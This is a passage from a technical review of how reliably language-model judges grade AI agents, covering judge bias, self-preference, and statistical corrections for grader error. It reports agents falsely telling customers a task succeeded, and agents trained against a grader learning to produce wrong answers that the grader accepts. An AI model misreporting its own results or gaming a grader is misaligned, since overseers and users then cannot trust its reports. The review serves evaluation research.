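The Judge Reliability Harness, a free tool from the research institute RAND, automates many such tests. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. A language model rewrote answers to change their layout, wording or length but not their meaning, so a reliable judge should have given them the same grades as the originals. The harness also submitted identical copies of answers.

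The table shows the share of grades that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges. The judges give yes-or-no verdicts on harmful content for FORTRESS and HarmBench, and score school essays from 1 to 6 for PERSUADE.

| Benchmark | Identical copies | Layout changed (three versions) | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 83% | 73% to 83% | 58% |
| HarmBench | 68% | 50% to 62% | 72% |
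| PERSUADE | 38% | 35% to 53% | 60% |

Results on unaltered copies weaken Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout do more harm than rewording that preserves meaning. On PERSUADE, the judges matched only 38% of the labels on unaltered essays, so most of their errors on reformatted essays can't be due to the formatting. Layout did more harm than paraphrasing only on HarmBench, and on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more. Each test also had only about ten items. Audits should include unaltered copies and subtract the error rate on them from the error rate on altered items.

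For agents, the harness edits transcripts so that they satisfy or violate the grading instructions. These edits change the right verdict, so they measure $a$ and $f$ rather than bias. With 16 transcripts of each kind, drawn from the agent safety benchmark AgentHarm, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each accepted two of the violations and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted five. Gemini wrongly rejected four of the satisfactory transcripts, and the others rejected one each. The intervals for the false acceptance rate, 14% to 56% for Opus and 3% to 36% for the others, are too wide to rank the judges. People also had to correct 14 of the 16 edited violations before using them.

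### Confident claims and named authors

Some tests pair a plain correct answer with a wrong one that has a persuasive feature. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses examples such as "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." A judge that chooses this answer has made an error, but it might accept the myth however it is worded. To isolate the effect of the confident tone, the auditor also has to test the same false claim without "It is an indisputable fact that".

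Judges' explanations are a poor guide to what influenced their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), experimenters labelled the author of an answer as a human, an LLM or unknown, and its date as 2025 or 1950. Swapping the labels revealed a bias toward answers labelled as human or recent, but the judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

A player's name can be useful evidence when a judge can't solve the problem, since strong players make better moves. In a one-feature test, however, the auditor assigns names without regard to the move, so they carry no information about its quality. Any effect they have on the verdicts is then a bias that could favour a well-known agent over an unknown one.

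### Agents' accounts of their own success

Agents often claim at the end of a run that the task is done. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a judge from accepting such claims without evidence. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, started with a generic set of grading instructions, or *rubric*, and graded runs whose true outcomes were known from the environment. A model then rewrote the rubric based on the judge's mistakes. The researchers kept the version that performed best on separate validation runs and left it unchanged for testing.

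In one test case, a flight-booking call failed because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that it had made the booking. The judge passed this run under the generic rubric and failed it under the new one, which required evidence that the agent had fulfilled the request.

On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the new rubric reduced false acceptances from 9 to 6 of 52 failed runs. That is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. All three changed verdicts were corrections, which would happen one time in eight if changes in either direction were equally likely. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, false acceptances fell from 23 to 22 of 47 failed runs.

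The judge was also very poor at recognising success. It accepted only 2 of the 10 successful τ-bench runs under either rubric, so its Youden index rose only from 0.03 to 0.08. The false acceptance rate did fall on these runs, but the judge could still barely tell success from failure. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a better rubric would help a capable judge.

It also doesn't measure how much the agents' claims influenced the judge. To test this in a scripted environment, the auditor could keep a failed run's tool calls and results unchanged and compare the judge's scores when the closing message claims success and when it is neutral. The judge's instructions would have to ask only about the final state of the environment, because otherwise the judge could rightly penalize the false claim itself.

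### Self-preference without a known answer

A judge may often prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a rival answers 60%, with independent errors. When exactly one of them is right, it is the first model 73% of the time, so a perfect judge would choose that model's answers at that rate. If the model judged these pairs itself and chose its own answers 73% of the time, that would not be evidence of bias. *Judging the Judges* acknowledges this problem in its own test of whether judges favour particular authors, since the answers may have differed in accuracy or completeness.

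In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for answer quality without using known answers. Twenty models answered 100 open-ended questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and the team treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answers and equally rated ones, with each pair shown in both orders. From the rate at which a model chose its own answer, the team subtracted the rate at which it chose a preselected answer in similar pairs written entirely by other models.

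Of the twenty models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Seven models failed a basic check because they identified the clearly better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the thirteen that passed, six favoured their own answers by more than eight percentage points, four disfavoured them by more than eight points, and three did neither.

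The method assumes that the two AI scorers correctly identified answers of equal quality. But their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. If both scorers undervalued something that LongCat does well, the method would count LongCat's correct preference as bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes a similar assumption, since it uses three other language models as its standard of quality.

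### Self-preference with a known answer

Known answers remove some of this ambiguity. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models on maths, general-knowledge and programming questions. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and most of these preferences were justified. On maths questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 97% of the cases where it chose its own.

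When the judge model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% on general knowledge. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. It could still be inability rather than bias, because a model that has just got a question wrong may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's work.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the better answer in the comparison. If the judge chooses the replacement over the better answer as often as it chose its own, authorship can't explain the error.

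On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the replacement answers, so only 10.4% was specific to the judge's own work. Averages across models hide differences between judges, some of which prefer other models' mistakes to their own. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave its own wrong maths answers a 28% chance of being better, and other models' wrong answers 30%. Qwen2.5-72B did favour itself, giving its own wrong answers 54% and others' 34%, but that result rests on only 20 questions.

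The puzzle experiments, where strong judges accepted more wrong answers from their own model family, lacked a control like this. The control isn't perfect, since one wrong answer may be more plausible than another, but the results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. In some of their tasks, the labels came from other language models, so the maths and programming results are the best evidence for an audit with known answers.

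### Reasoning, separate questions and repeated votes

Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length showed the least. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with their control in place, and self-preference seemed to increase in the Qwen models. These results are compatible if reasoning helps a judge recognise wrong answers without stopping it from favouring its own.

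Yang and colleagues asked the judge which answer was better on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four models they tested, all of which had strongly favoured their own answers. LongCat's self-preference fell by 70%, to about nine percentage points, while the other three models kept most of theirs. Asking for an explanation first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

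Repeated votes help only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right 90% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* models dependent errors by letting the probability of a correct vote vary between items. In that model, a correlation of 0.5 between votes lowers the majority's accuracy to 82%. In the AgentHarm test, the best panel of three judges scored 90.6%, the same as GPT-4o or Llama alone.

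## Applying the measured errors to agents' scores

An auditor who knows how often a grader errs can estimate an agent's true success rate from the rate the grader reports. The calculation is exact if the grader errs on that agent's work at the same rates as in the audit. If the rates differ, the corrected figure can be further from the true rate than the uncorrected one.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

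Suppose an agent succeeds at a share $p$ of its tasks (the $\pi$ of the earlier formulas). The judge passes a share $a$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures, so the share of all runs it passes is

$$q = pa + (1-p)f = f + Jp,$$

where $J = a - f$ is the Youden index. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{J}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, estimating $a$ and $f$ from labelled examples. The formula can't be used with a judge that has no skill ($J = 0$). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case because such a judge passes the same share of runs however often the agent succeeds.

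A hypothetical judge with $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, so that $J = 0.6$, scores two agents whose true success rates are 60% and 70%. It passes $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 66\%$ of the first agent's runs and 72% of the second's. The ranking is right, but the 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points because the judged gap is $J$ times the true one. The correction gives $(0.66 - 0.3)/0.6 = 60\%$ and $(0.72 - 0.3)/0.6 = 70\%$, which are the true rates.

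Dividing by $J$ also enlarges random error. If the auditor measured $a$ and $f$ on 100 items each and the judge scored 500 of the first agent's runs, the 95% interval around the corrected 60% is about ±11 points. An oracle can supply as many audit items as needed, and with enough of them the interval would narrow to about ±7 points. Checking the same 500 runs directly would give about ±4 points.

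### When one agent's failures are more convincing

Now suppose the judge passes 45% of the better agent's failures instead of 30%. It then passes $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.45 = 76.5\%$ of that agent's runs. The judged gap is 10.5 points, only half a point too large. An auditor who corrects both scores with the old rates gets 60% for the first agent and $(0.765 - 0.3)/0.6 = 77.5\%$ for the second. The corrected gap is 17.5 points, 7.5 points too large.

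The raw gap was nearly right because two errors nearly cancelled. Shrinkage reduced the better agent's lead by 4 points, and that agent's more convincing failures increased it by 4.5. The correction removed the shrinkage but also divided the 4.5 points by 0.6, which increased that error to 7.5 points.

The same thing happens in general. Let the subscript $o$ stand for the old agent, on whose work the auditor measured the rates, and $n$ for the new one. The change in error rates raises the new agent's judged score by

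$$\delta = (a_n - a_o)\,p_n + (f_n - f_o)(1 - p_n),$$

so that $q_n = f_o + J_o p_n + \delta$. Subtracting $q_o = f_o + J_o p_o$ gives the judged gap, and subtracting the true gap $p_n - p_o$ from that gives its error:

$$\text{error in the raw gap} = \delta - (1 - J_o)(p_n - p_o).$$

Correcting both scores with the old rates removes the second term and divides the first by $J_o$:

$$\text{error in the corrected gap} = \frac{\delta}{J_o}.$$

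Statisticians call an error rate *differential* if it differs between the groups being compared. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) derived these two expressions for successive versions of an agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) showed that any estimator that relies on another model's labelled answers cannot avoid dividing by $J$.

If the two agents are equally good, the raw error is $\delta$ and the corrected error is $\delta/J_o$, so reusing the old rates makes the comparison worse unless $\delta$ is zero. In the invented case, a rise of five percentage points in $f$ is enough to make the correction useless. The raw and corrected gaps are equally wrong when the judge passes 35% of the better agent's failures, and above that the raw gap is more accurate. If the better agent's failures are less convincing than the other's, the correction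 helps over a much wider range, until $f$ falls below 10%.

### The case for reusing solved-domain rates

A solved domain is a useful source of $a$ and $f$ because it has exact labels and unlimited items, and the auditor can easily measure the rates again whenever a provider updates the judge model. The results also give evidence about a grader's basic competence. If a grader passes obvious blunders in a small game with complete rules, developers have little reason to trust it on longer and vaguer tasks.

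Some evidence also suggests that a judge's error rates can hold steady across the models it judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. A regression estimated each judge's two acceptance rates from human annotations of five models' feedback. The largest error in its estimated success rates was 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of the judges. With $J$ around 0.2, even small differences in the acceptance rates would have caused large errors, so the rates must have been similar from model to model. But people had annotated the feedback of only six models, and all of it concerned the same programs.

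A solved game is much further from an agent's ordinary work. The judge has to look ahead on a board to recognise a losing move, whereas recognising an improper refund requires finding the relevant policy and noticing that the agent never read it. The judge's error rates on the two tasks may therefore differ.

The value of $f$ is an average over all the wrong work in the audit set, from obvious mistakes to subtle ones. The formula treats it as independent of $p$, but agents with different success rates usually fail in different ways. A weak agent fails at many easy tasks, often obviously, while a strong agent fails mostly on hard ones. Balancing right and wrong items in the audit doesn't fix this, because the wrong items still have to resemble the agent's own failures.

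Fiedler's experiment shows that error rates can vary widely between subjects. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a Youden index of 0.64 on Gemma 3's maths answers but only 0.18 on its biology answers. An auditor who applied the maths figure to biology would have greatly overestimated the judge.

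The rates also differed between the two answering models. In biology, the same judge had an index of 0.53 on Qwen's answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with a single set of rates increased those deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the 95% intervals excluded zero.

In maths, the judge's indices for the two models were much closer, and their intervals were compatible with no difference. Using one set of rates for both models still turned a true gap of 0.3 points into apparent deficits of 8.9 and 5.7 points. So it isn't safe to share rates between two models just because a test finds no significant difference in those rates.

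### Recalibration across domains

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether adjustments to judges' probabilities transfer between eight domains, including school mathematics, programming and summarisation. Each of the 13 judges gave a probability that an answer was correct. For 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and pair of domains, the researchers fitted a formula to adjust those probabilities in one domain, applied it in the other, and checked whether it worsened the Brier score there.

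For the eight main judges, a two-parameter formula from another domain did harm in 34% of transfers. Fitting a one-parameter formula to sixteen labels from the new domain reduced that to 9%. This comparison exaggerates the value of the new labels, because the formula changed as well. The two-parameter formula did harm in 12% of transfers when it was fitted to the new labels. The one-parameter formula did harm in only 13% even when it came from another domain, so simple adjustments carried over fairly well.

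The weakness of these judges probably explains much of that success. Their raw Brier scores averaged 0.41, while a judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25, so almost any formula that made their probabilities less extreme would have helped. The two-parameter formula from another domain made the probabilities of four somewhat stronger judges, which were better to begin with, worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was also harmful on average, whereas the same formula fitted to 16 labels from the new domain never was.

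Measured errors may not transfer safely even from a solved domain where the agents succeed about as often as they do in their real work. Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy between two domains barely predicted whether an adjustment would help. The correlation was 0.25 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, and neither was distinguishable from zero. These results concern stated probabilities and very small answering models, so they are indirect evidence about the acceptance rates of judges that score agents.

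### Difficulty and the agent's ability

Difficulty can strongly affect how accurately judges score agents, even within one kind of task. In the tool-calling benchmark AgentJudgeBench, Verma and colleagues found that judges' agreement with the scoring program fell from easy requests to ambiguous rewrites of them for all 30 combinations of agent and judge. Agreement fell about one and a half times as fast when judges had no reference sequence to consult.

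On hard requests, agreement with the program depended more on the choice of agent than on the choice of judge. The six judges agreed with the program 83% to 85% of the time when they scored Llama 3.3 70B, but only 69% to 73% when they scored the much weaker SmolLM3-3B. This was partly because the judges were instructed to give full marks by default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3 but by at most one point for the three strongest agents. An auditor who measures a judge's error rate on clear requests, or on a capable agent, may therefore underestimate it for hard requests or weaker agents.

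### Reusing rates from one version to the next

Li tested whether error rates measured on one agent can be reused for another agent doing the same tasks. Developers often face this situation when they release a new version of an agent and want to know whether it is better than the last. This is a much smaller change than going from a board game to agents' tasks, so if the old rates are inaccurate even here, rates from a board game are unlikely to be better.

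The main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which the project's own tests determine whether an agent's patch (code change) solves the problem. Three judges received the problem description and the patch, but not the test results. They scored 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that developers have run with many models. Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions to compare. Two smaller tests used customer-service agents from τ-bench and web agents from AgentRewardBench.

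| | Coding | Customer service | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 35 | 2 | 4 |
| Source of the reference labels | Software tests | Final state of the database | Experts |
| Average error in the raw gap, in points | 3.8 | About 7 (airline), 11 (retail) | 4.3 |
| Average error after correction with the other agent's rates | 19.5 | 28 (airline), 46 (retail) | 6.7 |
| Comparisons that the correction made worse | 59 of 60 | 16 of 16 | 58% of 180 |

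Random error explains only part of the increase in error from reusing old error rates. Reusing them made the average error 5.2 times as large in the real data, compared with 1.7 times in simulations of coding judges whose error rates depended on the task but not on the agent. Because the judges' Youden indices were low, with medians of 0.19 to 0.38, the correction multiplied any difference in error rates by roughly three to five. More than a third of the corrected success rates fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set them to those limits.

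A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the end. On the problems that all four judges scored, reusing old rates raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, so the harm from reusing them depends a good deal on the judge.

### Better coding agents, more convincing failures

The coding results closely match the invented example. Each judge's false acceptance rate varied between agents, from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol and from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

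Li compared failed patches for the same problem to separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the problem. The judges accepted failed patches from better agents more often. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this adjusted measure averaged 0.82, and the better half of the agents had false acceptance rates 21 to 26 points higher than the other half. The judges were also worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones when the agents were better. The same pattern appeared with eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same problems.

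Across the 60 comparisons, this differential error added an average of 6.8 points to the new version's lead, while shrinkage removed about 4. The raw comparisons therefore overestimated the lead by 2.8 points. Because the two errors partly cancelled, the judges still ranked the 35 agents fairly well.

The judges could still be overconfident in individual comparisons. All three found the version with Claude Opus 4.5 better than the one with Claude Opus 4, by 10 to 16 points, while the tests gave a difference of 4 points, with an interval that included zero. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a significant improvement where the tests did not, though no judge found a significant difference in the opposite direction to the tests.

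### A judge with a stricter standard

In customer service, one judge chose the wrong agent by the benchmark's standard. GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when graded on the final state of the retail database, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points better.

The store's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, while GPT-4o broke it much less often. The benchmark's scores do not depend on this rule, but the judge was asked whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful runs and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

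The judge may not have been wrong, since it applied a stricter definition of success than the reference did. Because the agents had different habits, this mismatch made the judge's measured error differ between them. Auditors could not have predicted this from Connect Four, which doesn't have the rule. Before correcting any score, the auditor should check that the judge's instructions and the reference labels define success in the same way.

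### Explanations that failed

Since the errors depend on the agent, adjusting the old rates requires predicting how the errors will change. Li tested whether other agents' success on a task predicted the judges' errors. On the web tasks, judges accepted more failures when other agents had succeeded, perhaps because those failures were near misses. Li therefore predicted the same for coding, but found the reverse. The judges' false acceptance rates fell by 38 to 48 points as the share of other agents that solved a problem rose from none to all. Adjusting the coding rates based on the web results would have moved them in the wrong direction.

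Agents' closing messages don't explain why better agents' failures are more convincing. The judges in the main coding test never saw these messages. In a separate test with 21 agents and 100 problems, three judges saw a patch alone, the patch with the agent's closing message, or the patch with a message the same agent had written about another problem. Adding the agent's own message changed the judges' false acceptance rates by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points, none distinguishable from zero. The intervals rule out average increases larger than about 1 to 3.5 points. The result doesn't extend to judges that read a whole trajectory, or to tasks where the judge has less independent evidence than a patch provides.

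### Imperfect labels in the coding test

Software tests can miss bugs, but they can also fail a good patch by requiring a detail that wasn't in the problem description. If this happens more often with strong agents' patches, the judges will appear too lenient toward those agents.

To look for this, Li gave GPT-5.5 a sample of patches along with the maintainers' solution and the relevant tests, but not the test results. Its verdicts contradicted the labels of 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and 49% of the successful ones that most had rejected. The rate was only 3% when the judges and the tests all agreed.

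Many of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be label errors. But GPT-5.5 disputed the strong agents' failures no more often than the weak agents', and adjusting for its objections barely changed the relation between ability and false acceptance. GPT-5.5 may miss the same problems the judges miss, and no person has yet reviewed the sample. The finding that $f$ rises with ability is well supported when measured against the tests, but the exact rates are uncertain.

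### A gate that passed everything

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passed or failed each test conversation. People who read the full transcripts of one batch found nine recurring faults, of which the gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, although the gate had passed all 100.

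The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix such a score. If the gate passes everything, $q = 1$. If we assume it never rejects good work, $a = 1$, and the formula gives $p = 1$, meaning no failures, for any $f$ below 1. If $f$ is also 1, the formula divides zero by zero.

Even when a gate rejects some runs, its pass rate may be a poor guide to the agent's true success rate. Suppose the gate passes 80% of failures and 90% of all runs. The true success rate is 50% if the gate never rejects good work, but 67% if it rejects 5% of good work. Zhang and colleagues had not measured how often their gate rejected good work, so they could give only a rough range.

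The language model that assigned the scores did detect faults, and it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric had headings only for customer intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the model filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes had any effect because the gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

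Auditing the language model on puzzles would have missed this problem. The auditor has to test the whole grading system, for instance by planting a fault in a conversation and checking whether the final verdict changes. The case covers one product, and one analyst confirmed the 23 defects, but the gate was disconnected in the software regardless of how anyone judges the transcripts.

### Agents trained against a grader

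Training raises the same problem, because every update produces a slightly different agent. It also pushes the agent toward the grader's errors, because the reward comes from the grader and reinforces wrong answers that the grader accepts along with right ones. Reversing the signs of a game-playing agent's scores ruined its Connect Four play, which shows that such an agent will learn from whatever scores it gets.

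Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its successes, 10% of its plain wrong answers and 60% of its polished wrong answers. If 40% of the wrong answers are polished, $f$, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, is 30% and the judged success rate is 66%. If training raises the polished share to 80%, $f$ rises to 50% and the judged success rate to 74%. The agent still succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge still accepts each kind of answer at the same rate, but correcting the new judged rate with the old $f$ gives an estimated success rate of 73%.

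Li mentions two earlier findings of this sort. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that when developers optimise a model against a fixed reward model for long enough, the reward keeps rising while true performance falls. Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that training on human feedback can make people accept more of a model's wrong answers.

This doesn't always happen quickly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, using their company's 26-billion-parameter judge as the reward. The judge gave a probability that the final answer was right. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and left it unchanged during training.

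In this case, the judge's calibration on other models' work carried over to the model in training. Over 25,600 of that model's answers, the judge's stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 points for a judge that was built on the same underlying model but used ordinary next-word probabilities. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true success rate throughout training, with no sign that the model was learning to fool the judge. The model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from an answer key and 72.8% when it was random.

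It carried over less well to harder problems of the same kind. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems the model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. The model scored 74.1% on the separate test, against 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge's false acceptance rate stayed at 9% to 10% during this training, so the miscalibration probably reflects the harder mix of problems more than any learned deception. They propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but have not tested this.

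The training results come from one run of at most 100 steps per reward, and the judge was far larger than the model it was training. A stronger model with more training might find weaknesses that this one did not.

### Labelling a sample of the agent's own work

The safest remedy is to check a small random sample of the current agent's runs and use the judge only to make the estimate more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. Let $\bar{Y}$ be the true success rate in the labelled sample, $q_{\text{sample}}$ the share of that sample that the judge passes, and $q_{\text{all}}$ the share of all runs that it passes. The estimate is

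$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}}).$$

The second term corrects for luck in the sample. If the judge passes fewer of the sampled runs than of the rest, the sample probably contains more failures than usual, and the estimate moves up. The weight $\lambda$ determines how far it moves, and a version called PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

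The better agent in the invented example has a true success rate of 70% and a judged rate of 76.5% over 1,000 runs. If the auditor checks 100 of those runs and finds 68 successes, while the judge passed 74, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate is $68 + 0.5 \times (76.5 - 74)$, or about 69%. The old rates gave an estimate of 77.5%.

The judge's errors don't bias this estimate if the weight is fixed in advance. They affect the sample and the full set alike, so the two judged rates are equal on average and the second term averages zero, however bad the judge is. If the judge is useless, its weight is near zero and the auditor is left with the labelled sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead magnifies the judge's scores more as $J$ falls.

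How much labelling the judge saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the truth. With a large pool of unlabelled runs, $n$ labels combined with the judge's verdicts can give an estimate as precise as up to $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels would give alone. For the better agent in the example, $\rho$ is about 0.49, so 100 labels can give the precision of about 131.

To compare two versions of an agent, the auditor checks both versions' runs on the same random tasks and applies the formula to the difference between their results. The savings are usually smaller in this case because the two versions succeed and fail at mostly the same tasks. The comparison therefore depends on the few tasks where they differ, and the judge helps much only if it scores both runs correctly on those tasks.

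In Li's coding data, checking 80 tasks without a judge gave an interval 14.9 points wide. PPI++ reduced that to 14.2 points, or about 5%. For web agents, it narrowed the interval by 13%. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1 instead of tuned, the coding interval widened to 19.8 points. Choosing more of the tasks on which the judge scored the two versions differently didn't help either.

With 80 tasks, the PPI++ interval contained the true difference in 94% of simulated coding audits, compared with 80% for intervals based on judge scores alone. With 20 tasks, the PPI++ figure fell to about 90% because the auditor had too little data to choose $\lambda$ well. Li suggests using at least about 40 tasks.

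A labelled sample can still give a misleading estimate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. The method is right on average over many random samples, but the estimate from any one of them can be poor. The labels also have to be right, and for most agents' work they will come from people or software tests instead of an exact oracle.

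Detecting a small difference between two versions still requires checking many tasks. Suppose the versions have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks and their success rates differ by five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a pool of 500 tasks, the auditor would have to check both versions on about 305 tasks without a judge, or 276 with a judge whose correlation is 0.46. To establish that the difference also holds for future tasks of the same kind, the auditor would need about 778 tasks without the judge or 613 with it, both more than the pool contains.
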